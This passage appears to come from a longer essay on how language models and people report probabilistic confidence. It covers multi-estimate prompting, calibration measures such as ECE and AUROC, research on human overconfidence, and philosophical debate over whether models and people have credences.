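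The mixed crowd was the most accurate of the four on only three of the eight questions, but its error was below the average for the three single-model crowds on seven. Mixing is therefore a sensible choice unless someone knows which model to trust on a question, in which case that model is the better choice. With eight questions, the exact counts mean little, but the pattern agrees with Fortuna and Bertalanič's.

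It may also be possible to learn how much weight to give each model. In *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, Douven (2026) collected one probability from each of 15 models on questions from a prediction market. Formulas that weighted the models using earlier questions were more accurate than any single model or simple average on questions resolved after the models' training data ended.

### Five estimates in one reply

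Asking a language model for several estimates at once takes less effort than asking for them separately. Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, tested this approach in a series of preregistered experiments. Jhang asked the model for five estimates and a weight for how likely each one was, then took the weighted average.

In one example, GPT-6.1 Sol was asked how likely it is that Tomasz, a man who spends his weekends hiking and recording birds, drives a long-haul truck and belongs to a birdwatching club. When asked for one number, it answered 2%. When asked for five in a separate conversation, it gave 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 3% and 5%, with weights of 0.15, 0.30, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.10. The weighted average is 1.925%, almost the same as the single answer.

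Asking for five estimates sometimes increased error. In one task, the prompt stated that an event had happened and then asked how likely it was, so the answer should have been 100%. This format increased the error of the open model gpt-oss-120b by about 10 percentage points but reduced that of Claude Sonnet 5.5 by about 4. The increase for gpt-oss-120b was the only effect in the main study's 45 preregistered tests that clearly exceeded the minimum size Jhang had set in advance for an effect to matter.

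A later experiment with four other models compared four ways of asking. Some problems required the models to update a probability on evidence. For example, if 10% of people have a disease, and a test detects 90% of cases but also gives a positive result for 10% of healthy people, someone who tests positive has a 50% chance of having it. Other problems gave the success or failure rates of two groups and asked for the overall chance of success. The table shows the average error in percentage points.

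| What the prompt requested | Updating on evidence | Success or failure framing |
|---|---|---|
| One number | 5.05 | 7.89 |
| One number after working through the arithmetic | 0.76 | 0.00 |
| Several estimates without weights | 7.75 | 0.08 |
| Several estimates with weights | 10.51 | 2.13 |

On the updating problems, asking for weighted estimates doubled the error. On the framing problems, it reduced the average error by almost 6 points, but only because Gemma 4's error fell by 31.5 points. The other three models' error rose by an average of 2.8 points. Working through the arithmetic was far more accurate than any list of estimates, because these problems had exact answers that the models could calculate.

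How Jhang combined the estimates made little difference. On the updating problems, the error was 10.51 points for the weighted average, 10.56 for a plain average of the same estimates, and 10.63 for the estimate with the highest weight. Averaging therefore removed only about 1% of the error, so nearly all of it must have been shared by the estimates in a reply.

This is to be expected, because a language model generates each estimate with the earlier ones already in its context. A mistake in the model's reasoning before the list can also affect every estimate in it. Asking for a list also encourages the model to place numbers on either side of a central one, much as a person might hedge around her first guess, and averaging them mostly recovers the central number.

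Averaging reduces noise much less when the noise is correlated across estimates. If each estimate has noise variance σ² and the noise in any two has a correlation of *r*, the average of five has a noise variance of σ²(1 + 4*r*)/5. That is 20% of σ² when the noise is independent and 92% when *r* is 0.9. Asking the question in five separate conversations would make the noise independent, but it would not remove the error that the model makes every time. Five weighted estimates in one reply are better understood as a single confidence report in the form of a distribution. In Tomasz's case, that report shows how GPT-6.1 Sol spread its stated confidence between 0.5% and 5%, but not how much its answer would vary if someone asked again.

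## How the answer format changes measured overconfidence

People can report their confidence in different formats, such as a single percentage or a list of weighted estimates. The format can change how well they seem to know the limits of their knowledge. In some experiments, the same people are realistic in one format and badly overconfident in another.

Overconfidence is the gap between how often people expect to be right and how often they are right. Psychologists measure it in three main formats.

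| Format | What people report | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | How likely each answer is to be right | Average probability minus the share of answers that are right |
| Interval | A range that they are, say, 90% sure contains the true figure | 90% minus the share of ranges that contain it |
| Count | How many answers in a set are right | Estimated number minus the actual number |

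Suppose Greta takes a quiz on the heights of 20 Alpine peaks. She knows none of them, but each question reminds her of the heights of three other peaks, picked at random. The quizmaster first asks for a range that is certain to contain each true height, and Greta gives the lowest and highest of the three she recalls. The true height and the three recalled ones are all random, so the true one is the highest of the four a quarter of the time and the lowest another quarter. About half of her ranges therefore miss, and she is overconfident by 50 percentage points.

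The quizmaster then asks how likely each peak is to be between 2,400 and 3,200 metres high, a range that contains half of all the peaks. Greta answers with the share of her three recalled heights that fall in that range. Her answers average 50%, and about half of the 20 peaks are in the range, so her overconfidence is zero. Finally, the quizmaster asks how many of her own ranges were right. Greta usually gets about half the answers right in such quizzes, so she says ten, and her overconfidence is zero again.

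### Single answers and totals

Gigerenzer, Hoffrage and Kleinbölting (1991), in *Probabilistic Mental Models*, compared people's confidence in individual answers with their estimates of how many answers they had got right. In the first experiment, 80 German students answered 350 two-option questions. Fifty were general-knowledge questions from an earlier study, such as whether Buddha or Aristotle was born first. The other 300 asked which of two West German cities had more inhabitants, using every pairing of 25 randomly chosen cities. Students gave a probability from 50% to 100% that each answer was correct and, after every 50 questions, estimated how many of those 50 they had got right.

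A second experiment used 97 new students and a similar set of questions. The table includes only the students who again estimated their total after every 50 answers.

| Experiment and questions | Answers right | Average confidence | Estimated share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, general knowledge | 52.9% | 66.7% | 50.6% |
| First, random pairs of cities | 71.7% | 70.8% | 53.2% |
| Second, general knowledge | 56.8% | 71.0% | 52.0% |
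| Second, random pairs of cities | 74.5% | 79.2% | 63.5% |

On general knowledge, students were overconfident by about 14 points when they judged single answers, but their estimates of how many questions they got right were only slightly too low. On random pairs of cities, their confidence in single answers was close to realistic, but they underestimated how many they got right by 11 to 18 points. So asking for a total is not always more accurate than asking about each answer.

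Gigerenzer and colleagues explain both results by the experience people draw on. A student who can't recall two cities' populations may look for a clue, such as which city has a football team in the top league. When only one of two large West German cities had such a team, that city was the bigger one 91% of the time. A student who has learned this from experience can be 91% confident and will be right 91% of the time, as long as the pairs are random. But quiz writers like questions on which good clues fail, such as whether New York or Rome is farther north. (Rome is.)

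When students estimate their total number of correct answers, they think of earlier quizzes instead of cities. Those quizzes also contained misleading questions, so the students' estimates are about right for an ordinary quiz and too low for random pairs of cities.

The two kinds of judgment are inconsistent if the probabilities express degrees of belief. Someone whose confidence averages 71% across 50 answers should expect 0.71 × 50, or 35.5, to be right, whether or not the answers are independent. The students in the second experiment averaged 71% confidence on general knowledge questions but expected only 26 of 50 answers to be right. Gigerenzer and colleagues reply that the two figures can't conflict for a strict frequentist, who thinks probability applies only to long series of events. This defends the students against the charge of breaking the rules of probability only by denying that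 their confidence in a single answer was a probability.

The students seem to have judged their confidence in each answer separately from the share of their answers that were right. The instructions in the second experiment said that X% of the answers given a probability of X% should be right. Yet 67 of the 97 students later estimated that fewer than 100% of their "100%" answers were right. Most explained in interviews that they had been certain each time, but knew that some of those answers would be wrong and couldn't say which.

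The gap between confidence and totals does not seem to come from the scale. About half of the students in the second experiment could give probabilities from 0% to 100%, which let them say that they now thought their answer was probably wrong. They hardly ever did, and their overconfidence on general knowledge was 14.4 points, compared with 16.4 points on the scale that started at 50%.

### Producing and judging intervals

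Klayman, Soll and colleagues (1999), in *Overconfidence*, found little general overconfidence on questions with two options but pronounced overconfidence when people had to produce intervals. According to Moore and Healy, people's 90% intervals contain the right answer less than half the time. They call this excessive certainty overprecision. If a person's uncertainty follows a bell curve, a 90% interval that is right only half the time is about 41% as wide as it should be.

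Comparisons like these can be unfair because two-option questions and interval requests concern different things. Juslin, Wennerholm and Olsson compared the formats in 1999 and also found far more overconfidence with intervals. But people in such studies judged the probability of claims with one limit, such as that Burma has more than 75 million inhabitants, whereas an interval has two limits.

*Naïve Sampling and Format Dependence in Subjective Probability Calibration* (Hansson, Juslin and Winman, 2003) compared two answer formats using the same intervals. For randomly chosen countries, 20 students gave the smallest interval that they were 50%, 75% or 100% certain contained the population. Another 20 students judged how likely each of those intervals was to contain the population. The judges were overconfident by about 10 points, significantly less than the students who had produced the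 intervals. When the judges then produced intervals themselves, they were about as overconfident as the first group, so the gap was not simply due to differences in knowledge or temperament between the groups.

### Why small samples make intervals too narrow

Hansson and colleagues explain the difference with the naive sampling model, in which people recall a few similar cases and treat them as representative of all cases. Someone asked about Burma's population may remember that Burma is in Asia and recall the populations of four other Asian countries. To judge how likely a given interval is to contain Burma's population, they report the share of the four populations that fall inside it. To produce a 50% interval, they choose limits that leave out the top and bottom quarters of the four populations.

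The share of recalled countries that fall inside the interval is right on average, however few she recalls. If 30% of Asian countries fall inside the interval, each country she recalls at random has a 30% chance of doing so, and the share averages 30% over many samples. Burma can't be among the countries she recalls, but this causes only a small error.

The interval is too narrow on average because a few cases rarely include the extremes. It may also be in the wrong place, since a sample of four countries can happen to include only large ones. Hansson and colleagues calculate that a 50% interval based on four values from a bell curve contains only 39% of all values, even if it has the right centre. Allowing for an off-centre sample reduces this to 34%.

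Greta's quiz gives a simple formula for "100%" intervals. If she recalls *n* heights and uses the lowest and highest as her limits, the unknown height is equally likely to take any of the *n* + 1 places in the order. It falls outside the interval only in the first and last place, so

chance that the interval is right = (*n* − 1)/(*n* + 1)

Greta's interval would be right 50% of the time if she recalled three heights and 75% if she recalled seven, and she would need 19 to be right 90% of the time. Hansson and colleagues report that "100%" intervals are often right only about 40% of the time. If small samples were the only cause, people would be recalling only two or three cases, so other errors, such as misremembered figures, probably contribute.

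The model is naive because it assumes that people don't correct for having recalled so few cases, whereas the Bayesian sampler described earlier includes such a correction. In a simulation with the populations of 188 countries, naive sampling produced extreme overconfidence when it generated intervals and almost none when it used new samples to judge them. But the students who judged intervals were still overconfident by 10 points. Hansson and colleagues suggest this happened because the two groups tended to recall the same countries. If one student bases an interval on China, Japan and Thailand, and another judges it by thinking of the same three countries, all three will fall inside and the interval will seem certain to be right.

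Correcting people's intervals by widening them is difficult because the right amount depends on how many cases each person recalled. That number varies between people and subjects, and a statistician can't observe it. This may be one reason for a view in the psychologist Jon Baron's 2025 blog post, *An idea for getting approximately calibrated 50 subjective probability ranges*. Baron says that he doesn't know the literature very well, but that it generally suggests no mathematical fix will work consistently, while some psychological ones might help a lot. He lists a 2004 paper by Winman, Hansson and Juslin, which proposes having people evaluate intervals to reduce overconfidence.

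### Other explanations

Misleading questions explain some overconfidence, but not the difference between producing and judging intervals. The evidence for their effect is good in the probability format. When Gigerenzer and colleagues selected 50 pairs of cities that were as hard as the general-knowledge questions, overconfidence returned. They also cite a 1987 study by Ronis and Yates, in which people were more overconfident about general knowledge than about upcoming basketball games, although they got more of the general-knowledge questions right. Nobody could have selected the games for their surprising results. But when Hansson and colleagues chose countries at random, people's intervals were still too narrow.

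Random error in people's responses could make their intervals look overconfident even if the intervals had the right width on average. Suppose half of someone's 90% intervals are half as wide as they should be, and the rest are one and a half times as wide. If their errors follow a bell curve, the narrow intervals will contain the true answer 59% of the time and the wide ones 99%. The average is 79% rather than 90% because narrowing an interval lowers its hit rate more than widening it by the same amount raises it. Random error in a stated probability, by contrast, leaves the average unchanged if it is equally likely to go up or down.

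Random error in interval width can't easily explain why 90% intervals contain the true value less than half the time. Even if half of the intervals had no width at all and the rest were twice as wide as they should be, about 50% would contain it. Most people's intervals are therefore probably too narrow on average, not just inconsistent. Naive sampling also predicts that people who recall more cases will give more accurate intervals, while random error doesn't predict this.

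People may also give narrow intervals because they want to be informative. Someone who says that Burma has between one million and a billion inhabitants is right but hasn't told anyone much. Hansson and colleagues asked for the "smallest" interval, which may have encouraged this. If people knowingly trade accuracy for information, they should admit that many of their intervals are wrong. *Inferring uncertainty from interval estimates* describes a 2005 experiment by Teigen and Jørgensen in which people did admit this. After giving intervals with a requested confidence of 90%, for example, they estimated that the true figure would fall inside them only 50% of the time.

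Naive sampling can explain this only if people recall new cases when they evaluate their intervals. If Greta thought of the same three peaks again, she would still be certain. She might also think of how well she usually does in quizzes, as Gigerenzer's students seem to have done when they estimated their totals.

Paying people for 90% intervals that are right 90% of the time could help to separate these explanations. People who had been trying to be informative could widen their intervals, but people who don't realise how little they have recalled would see no reason to. Soll, Palley and Klayman (2023) describe an intermediate possibility in the subtitle of *Overconfidence in Probability Distributions*, which is that people know that they don't know, but "they don't know what to do about it". Such people would try to widen their intervals but might still get the width wrong.

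### Two ways of scoring confidence

Average overconfidence can hide errors that cancel out. When the quizmaster asked about the range from 2,400 to 3,200 metres, Greta's average probability was right, but her individual answers were poor. Three random peaks give no information about the peak in question, so that peak was in the range half the time whether she said 0%, 33%, 67% or 100%.

Expected calibration error (ECE) detects this. Researchers sort answers into bins by confidence, often ten of equal width. For each bin, they take the absolute difference between average confidence and the share of answers that are right. They then average these differences, weighting each bin by its number of answers. A perfectly calibrated person would score 0. Greta says 0% or 100% a quarter of the time, with an error of 0.5, and 33% or 67% the rest of the time, with an error of about 0.17. Her ECE is 0.25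 × 0.5 + 0.75 × 0.17, or about 0.25.

Another measure, AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Suppose two right answers have confidences of 0.9 and 0.6, and two wrong ones have 0.7 and 0.5. The right answer has the higher confidence in three of the four pairs, so AUROC is 0.75. Halving all four confidences would leave AUROC unchanged, since it depends only on their order, but would usually change ECE. AUROC is 0.5 when confidence is no better than chance at separating right from wrong answers.

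### The same answers in a different context

Researchers often ask whether verbalized or token confidence is the better guide to a language model's accuracy. In the experiment described earlier, Kim and Kang scored the fixed answers of five small open models after different preceding texts, and which measure was the better guide depended heavily on the text. Each model had stated a probability along with its answer, so verbalized confidence stayed fixed and only token confidence changed. The table gives averages over the 20 settings (combinations of model and dataset).

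| Average over 20 settings | Verbalized confidence | Token confidence after the bare question | Token confidence after the original prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECE (lower is better) | 0.433 | 0.309 | 0.308 |
| AUROC (higher is better) | 0.702 | 0.568 | 0.757 |

Average ECE barely changed because large changes in individual settings cancelled out. After the bare question, the absolute difference in ECE between verbalized and token confidence averaged 0.304. Changing the context shifted this difference by an average of 0.287 in either direction. In eight of the 20 settings, the change in context reversed which kind of confidence was better calibrated.

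The changes went in both directions because average token confidence was below the share of right answers in 18 of the 20 settings after the bare question, but above it in all 20 after the original prompt. The same answers could therefore look underconfident or overconfident depending on how the researcher measured confidence. The original prompt usually gave the better ECE where a model got more than half of the questions right, and the bare question always did where a model got fewer than half right.

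The context also changed which kind of confidence better distinguished right answers from wrong ones, as measured by average AUROC. After the bare question, verbalized confidence had the higher AUROC by an average of 0.145, but after the original prompt, token confidence had the higher average. The change of context shifted the difference by 0.189. Chance is unlikely to explain most of these changes, because the 95% interval for the change excluded zero in 19 settings for ECE and in 17 for AUROC.

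Kim and Kang also added the parts of the original prompt one at a time. Telling the model to give only a short guess had the largest effect on AUROC, while asking for a probability had little. A likely reason is that token confidence depends on how the model is likely to phrase its reply as well as on which answer it is likely to give. After a bare question, a model may start with a full sentence, so even an answer it would usually give is unlikely to come first. The instruction to give a short guess can shift more of the probability to the answer itself.

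The multiple-choice results support this explanation. When every prompt, including the comparison prompt, required the models to answer with a letter, changing the context moved the difference in ECE by 0.057 or less for four of the five models. But the figure for Qwen3.5-9B was still 0.148 on one dataset and 0.343 on the other, so phrasing is probably not the whole explanation.

The models' verbalized confidence was flawed too, averaging 0.91 for right answers and 0.81 for wrong ones. Kim and Kang also inserted answers into the models' replies, so that the models supplied only the probability. On trivia questions, the models gave 0.114 more confidence to the standard name for the right answer than to another accepted name for it. They gave the right answer only 0.056 more than a wrong answer from another model, and in 22% of cases they gave it less.

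Context still changed the difference in ECE by 0.274 when the response scale was 0–100 instead of 0–1. Kim and Kang cite Dai and Wang's *Rescaling confidence* (2026) as evidence that the scale also affects the probabilities models state.

Four larger models, with up to 72 billion parameters, showed changes at least as big as those in the small ones. Kim and Kang did not test the most capable commercial models, longer answers, or models that reason before they answer, so the size of the effect in current leading systems is unknown. Their results are still good evidence that researchers comparing verbalized and token confidence need to state the full prompt.

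### One credence or different capacities?

If Greta had a single probability distribution for a peak's height and could report it without error, her answers would agree across formats. She would give a 90% probability that the height falls inside her 90% interval. When her answers disagree, the formats may be measuring one credence badly, or they may draw on different knowledge or abilities.

The naive sampling model needs only one body of knowledge to explain why the two formats give different results. Greta uses the same kind of memories to produce an interval and to judge one, but a small sample is a better guide to a proportion than to a spread. In both formats she relies on a store of memories rather than a distribution, since she recalls only a few heights at a time and never works out how all of them are spread.

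Gigerenzer's results suggest that single answers and totals draw on different knowledge. In the second experiment, some students estimated how many of their last two answers were right instead of their last 50. On general knowledge, this reduced the gap between their confidence and their estimates from 18.9 to 6.9 points. The length of the series had no significant effect on confidence itself, so the estimates must have moved. Students could probably remember how confident they had been about two answers and based their estimate on that, but fell back on their experience of quizzes when there were 50. (Estimates for two answers can only be 0, 1 or 2, so rounding may have contributed.)

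If two answer formats measure the same credence on different scales, with little random error, they should rank answers in roughly the same order, and one formula should convert between them. Token confidence does not meet these conditions across contexts. Kim and Kang fitted a correction that made token confidence as well calibrated as possible in one context, then applied it to the same answers in the other context. Average Brier scores were 0.12 to 0.15 worse than the 0.17 to 0.20 obtained with a correction fitted in that second context. The two sets of confidence scores are therefore not one quantity on two scales, though both could still be distorted measures of one credence if phrasing affects some answers more than others.

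An experimenter could test whether people use different knowledge for different answer formats by giving them information that bears on every format. Gigerenzer and colleagues warned half of the students in their first experiment that people tend to overestimate their knowledge, but the warning had no detectable effect on confidence and hardly changed the students' estimates of how many answers they got right. A more specific message might work better, such as that a quiz writer had chosen pairs of cities for which the obvious clues fail. Someone who combined everything she knew into one credence should then lower both her confidence in each answer and her estimated total. If only the total fell, she would be using what she knew about the quiz to estimate the total but not to judge each answer.

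## What human inconsistency shows about having a credence

Gigerenzer's students averaged 71% confidence in their answers but expected only 26 of 50 to be right, and hardly anyone would conclude that they had no degrees of confidence at all. The parity argument extends the same tolerance to language models:

1. People have credences.
2. People's confidence reports depend on context.
3. So context-dependent reports do not by themselves rule out credences.
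4. Language models' reports depend on context in relevantly the same way as people's.
5. So this dependence does not by itself rule out credences in language models.

The parity argument's conclusion is only that unstable answers don't prove that something lacks credences. Stable answers don't prove that it has them either, since a printed encyclopedia gives the same answer every time and has no credences. *Deflating Deflationism* (Keeling, Grzankowski and colleagues, 2025) calls people who accept at least some claims about the minds of language models inflationists, and more sceptical people deflationists. The parity argument removes one deflationist objection but gives inflationists no positive evidence.

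Smolin and Wilder accept that people have credences despite being inconsistent. They observe that the contradictions researchers have found in language models all occur in people too, because people convert their "fuzzy beliefs" into numbers and actions imperfectly. But some philosophers have disputed that people have credences at all.

### Whether people have credences

Holton (2014), in *Intention as a Model for Belief*, doubts that people have anything like credences as philosophers usually understand them. He thinks beliefs are all-or-nothing states that, like intentions, stay fixed long enough for people to plan around them.

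Part of his case concerns memory. Someone who revised her credences by the rules of probability would have to remember how likely each claim is given the others. For 20 true-or-false claims, a complete record would cover 2²⁰ combinations, or just over a million.

He also argues that people tend to ignore uncertainty when they reason. In experiments by Barbara Malt and colleagues, some people read that an animal in a story was probably a dog, and others read that it was definitely a dog. Both groups judged it about equally likely to chew slippers, even though the first group remembered that it was only probably a dog. If there is a 75% chance that the animal is a dog, 60% of dogs chew slippers, and other animals never do, the probability that it chews slippers is 45%, but someone who ignores the uncertainty will answer 60%.

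Holton's third point is that people say "I believe there is a 70% chance of rain", but not "I believe to degree 70% that it will rain". On his view, the number is part of what the speaker believes, and belief itself does not come in degrees. Jackson's *The Cognitive Science of Credence* mentions an argument by some psychologists that everyday talk of a 70% chance of rain shows people have probabilistic attitudes. Such talk can't settle the dispute, because Holton takes it to express ordinary beliefs about chances.

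None of this shows that people lack degrees of confidence. The memory argument counts against a stored set of credences, but a person who works out a probability when she needs one, perhaps by sampling a few memories, doesn't have to store them all. The people in the slipper experiment remembered that the animal was only probably a dog, but failed to use that information. Holton allows that people can suspect something without being sure, or be more confident of one thing than of another. *Games, Beliefs and Credences* concludes that his attack on credences fails, although it accepts that the attack reveals constraints on any theory of belief.

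Jackson groups Holton with Terence Horgan as philosophers who deny that people have credences with exact values but accept that they have levels of confidence. That view is weaker and easier to defend than Holton's own claim that people cannot form credences at all.

If Holton is right, the parity argument fails because its first premise is false. But the sceptic about language models then can't use the lack of a stable numerical credence to set models apart from people, since people lack one too. The sceptic could reasonably ask instead whether models have all-or-nothing beliefs that are stable enough to plan around. Shifts in a model's stated probabilities don't answer that question. A person's estimate of the chance of rain in Lisbon can drift from 60% to 50% while she still believes that Lisbon is in Portugal.

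A less drastic objection is that people have credences, but not exact ones. According to Jackson, epistemologists no longer assume that a credence is always a single number, even in a rational person. The person in the rainfall example gave 65% to the direct question, 60% to the reversed one, 40% after questions about beach holidays, and "70 to 80" when she had to pick a band. If her credence is a range from 40% to 80%, all four answers fall inside it. When asked for one number, she then has to pick one from the range, and context may influence which one she picks.

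Imprecise credences can produce incoherent reports without being incoherent themselves. Suppose Clara thinks only that each of the three possible causes of the ferry's cancellation has a probability of at least 1/6. Because the three probabilities must sum to 1, none can exceed 2/3. If she is asked how probable each cause is and answers with the midpoint of that range, she will say 5/12 each time, and her answers will sum to 5/4.

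| Description of the cause | Range | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Bad weather | 17% to 67% | 42% |
| A mechanical fault | 17% to 67% | 42% |
| A crew shortage | 17% to 67% | 42% |
| Something other than bad weather | 33% to 83% | 58% |

Her answers for the three causes add up to 125%, while her answers for bad weather and for something else add up to 100%. Support theory and a tendency to give each option an equal share both predict this pattern, but here it comes from an imprecise credence that breaks no rule of probability.

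A wide enough range fits almost any set of answers, which weakens this account. It also doesn't explain why questions about beach holidays should push Ines toward the low end of her range. Researchers could test the account by asking people for a range first and checking whether their later answers stay inside it.

If people's credences are imprecise, few people have one stable, context-free number for a claim like the one about rainfall, and it would be unreasonable to require a language model to have one. A fairer requirement would be a stable range. People might not meet that requirement either, since the intervals they give are usually too narrow and may depend on which few cases they recall.

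### Whether context changes the report or the credence

The second premise, that people's confidence reports depend on context, is well supported. Removing branches from a fault tree raised the share of car-starting failures that students attributed to the battery from 26% to 43%. But these experiments measured reports, which can change without a change in credence.

In 1926, the philosopher Frank Ramsey proposed measuring degrees of belief through bets, but he saw that offering someone a bet may change their opinion, much as introducing an electric charge to measure a field can disturb the field. As Jackson notes, Ramsey also held that the degree of a belief is roughly how far we are prepared to act on it. If he was right, Ines's credence should affect how she acts as well as the number she gives.

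The questions about beach holidays could have lowered her answer from 65% to 40% by distorting her report without changing her credence. They could also have changed her credence by reminding her of dry days in Portugal. Or she may have had no credence about the rainfall until someone asked, and constructed a different one in each context.

Her later choices would help show whether the questions distorted only her report or changed her credence. Suppose the experimenter then asks Ines which of the two cities she would pick for a year of outdoor work. If only her report was distorted, she should choose as she would have without the questions. If her credence changed, she should be more willing to choose Lisbon. The test can't show whether she had a credence before anyone asked, because even the first question might have created it.

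Smolin and Wilder ran a similar test on two language models. Each time a model reasoned about a case, they collected three probability reports and 13 decisions that followed from that reasoning. Reports generally predicted decisions better when both followed the same piece of reasoning than when they followed different reasoning about the same case. This suggests that the reasoning affected the model's decisions as well as its stated probabilities, which would not happen if it distorted only the reports. Reports still predicted decisions to some extent when the reasoning differed, so part of what guided the decisions was common to all the conversations.

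Smolin and Wilder conclude that it is sometimes useful to distinguish a model's beliefs from those of an instance, which is the model together with the text in its context. On that view, two instances can give different probabilities without contradiction, just as two people can hold different opinions without either being inconsistent. A shift within a single conversation is more comparable to a shift in one person's answers.

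### One person, two answers

Suppose Ines's choices do follow her reports, so that in one context she acts as if Lisbon were wetter and in another as if it were drier. Whether she then has a credence about the rainfall depends on what credences are.

Some theorists identified credences with dispositions to bet. On their account, Ines has a credence of 0.65 in a claim if she would pay 65 cents for a ticket that is worth a dollar if the claim is true. Jackson recounts a counterexample by Lina Eriksson and Alan Hájek, in which a Zen monk is sure that the mountain across the valley is Everest but has no inclination to bet, because the monk is indifferent among all things. A broader dispositional account can also include what people say and what surprises them.

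When these dispositions conflict, there may be no clear answer. In *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs*, Schwitzgebel discusses people who sincerely say that all races are equally intelligent but are disposed to act as if they were not. He calls these "in-between" cases, in which it is not quite right to say either that the person has the belief or that she lacks it. Ines could be in between in this way with respect to a credence of 0.65. Her two answers would then show only that no single number describes her attitude to the claim well, not that she has no attitude to it.

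Smolin and Wilder quote an interpretationist definition from Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman, under which a system has certain beliefs and desires if and only if the hypothesis that it is rational and has them predicts its actions sufficiently well. A credence of 0.55 might predict Ines's behaviour across many contexts even if she never reports that number. If no number predicts her behaviour much better than chance, then on this view she has no credence about the rainfall.

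The word "rational" makes this definition demanding, because contradictory choices count against rationality. Smolin and Wilder relax the definition by letting the link between belief and action vary between prompts. In some of their prompts, the instruction was to act if the probability was above one in three. Others described missing a case as twice as bad as a false alarm, or offered a bet that won two points or lost one. For someone who cares only about average winnings, the bet is worth taking when 2*p* − (1 − *p*) is above zero, which is again a probability above one in three. When the prompt described a bet, weaker models often needed a higher degree of belief before they would act. A single belief with a different cut-off for each description can account for this difference.

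If the link between belief and action can take any form, one number can encode any behaviour, so successful prediction from that number is no evidence that it represents a degree of belief. Smolin and Wilder therefore allow only links in which a higher degree of belief makes the action more likely.

On a third approach, which Andy Egan, Adam Elga and Agustín Rayo have developed, a person's beliefs form separate fragments that guide her in different circumstances. Elga and Rayo point out that many people can't think of an English word ending in "mt", but agree at once that "dreamt" is one. It would be misleading to say without qualification that these people know of such a word or that they don't, because they can use the information to recognize the word but not to come up with it. Similarly, Ines may have a credence of 0.65 for some purposes and 0.40 for others, but no credence independent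 of context.

This account is too permissive unless each fragment guides more than one response. Otherwise, we could describe even a random respondent as having a separate fragment for every question. Smolin and Wilder provide a partial check for language models: using two hidden numbers per case instead of one did not detectably improve their predictions, so their results show no sign of separate fragments. But their prompts varied how the model had to respond and not the preceding discussion, and fragmentation would be most likely to appear when the discussion varies.

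On all three accounts, someone who answers differently in two contexts can still have a belief-like attitude to the claim. The accounts differ on whether a single number can describe that attitude.

### Stability as a condition, a norm and a test

Human inconsistency shows that context-dependent reports are compatible with credences only if people have credences in the same claims on which their reports vary. A person may have a firm credence of 0.5 that a fair coin will land heads, and give shifting answers about rainfall she has never considered. We could not learn from her case whether someone can have a credence in a claim while giving shifting answers about it.

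A better example is a person who clearly has an opinion on a question but whose answer to it still changes with context. Krosnick and Schuman's respondents who were very certain about future oil supplies come close, because the order of the options still affected their predictions, although they weren't giving probabilities. The inference also applies only to the kind and amount of inconsistency that people show, so a far more erratic respondent would need a separate defence.

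How much human inconsistency matters depends on which demand for stability we have in mind.

Human inconsistency makes stability much less appealing as a condition for having credences at all. Jackson writes that early theorists, including Ramsey and David Lewis, took credences to be coherent by definition, whereas many philosophers now treat coherence as a requirement that irrational people fail to meet. A defender of the strict condition can keep it by denying that people have credences, but the differences in confidence that credences were meant to explain would remain. For example, Jackson is more confident that the sun will rise tomorrow than that she will get to the gym later today, and on the strict view we would need another name for that difference.

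Some philosophers make stability part of belief. Dies and colleagues base their measure on Hannes Leitgeb's proposal that a belief must stay sufficiently probable given any claim the believer does not reject. This proposal offers little support for the strict condition on credences, because it concerns all-or-nothing belief and how other claims affect its probability, not how wording does.

If rationality requires stable credences, it still does when people fail to have them, just as widespread mistakes in arithmetic do not change the rules of addition. *Are Language Models Rational?* (Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, 2024) draws on James Joyce's proof that incoherent credences are needlessly inaccurate. Suppose someone has a credence of 0.6 in rain and 0.6 in no rain. Whatever the weather, her squared errors are 0.16 and 0.36, a total of 0.52. Credences of 0.5 in each would lower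 the total to 0.50 without her knowing anything more about the weather.

Similar reasoning applies to a credence that changes with context. If Ines has a credence of 0.65 in one context and 0.40 in another, her squared errors total 0.48 if the claim is true and 0.58 if it is false. If she instead had the average credence, 0.525, in both contexts, the totals would be 0.45 and 0.55. Her total error would be lower either way, as long as the two contexts count equally and neither contains evidence about rainfall.

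Hofweber and colleagues think that the norms of rationality apply to some language models but not others. A toaster has no coherent beliefs, but it isn't irrational, because the norms don't apply to it. They think the same is true of models trained only to predict text, because the internal states of these models are meant to match the text, not to be true. In their view, further training for truthfulness gives a model truth as an aim, and the norms then apply to it as much as to people.

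Even so, an incoherent answer from such a model is hard to interpret, because it could be a failure of rationality or a success at the model's original task of matching text that contradicts itself. Hofweber and colleagues therefore propose training models from scratch on text whose coherence researchers control. They report that in related work, a model's internal probabilities seemed to track how incoherent its training text was. They argue that people have less of an excuse for incoherence, because people learn from a world without contradictions. The difference may be one of degree, since people also learn from books and from each other.

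A measurement should still depend on the credence and not on the phrasing, although human inconsistency shows that this requirement is hard to satisfy for people too. Human responses do suggest how to test it fairly. *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance* (2026) points out that different answers to two paraphrases are not evidence of failure if readers might legitimately understand the paraphrases differently. The abortion questions are a human example, if respondents who had already answered about birth defects took the later question to exclude them. The paper therefore studies negation, where researchers can specify in advance how the answers to two versions should be related.

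A measurement also should not rest on only one kind of report. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) cites research by Freedman and Toni suggesting that language models cannot report credences that satisfy basic axioms of probability. It also cites Herrmann and Levinstein's view that attributing a belief requires accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use, where use means that the model relies on the belief when it produces its output. A model could state probabilities that violate these axioms and still have something like a belief that meets the other conditions to a useful degree.

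### Where to look for a model's credence

Keeling and Street separate the question of whether language models have credences from the question of how to measure them. They think scientists who attribute credences to language models generally mean it literally. Many of these scientists want to build honest models and distinguish a model that reports its own confidence from one that only imitates a well-calibrated person. Keeling and Street find it plausible that language models have credences but consider the evidence inconclusive.

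Keeling and Street argue that language models have credences by inference to the best explanation. If a model can move through a simulated space by text commands and then describe the layout, degrees of confidence about the space might explain how, but so might learned patterns in language. Researchers can also train probes to predict from a model's activations whether a sentence is true, with better than chance accuracy. Keeling and Street argue that the activations need not encode beliefs, since desires that happened to correlate with the truth would allow the same predictions.

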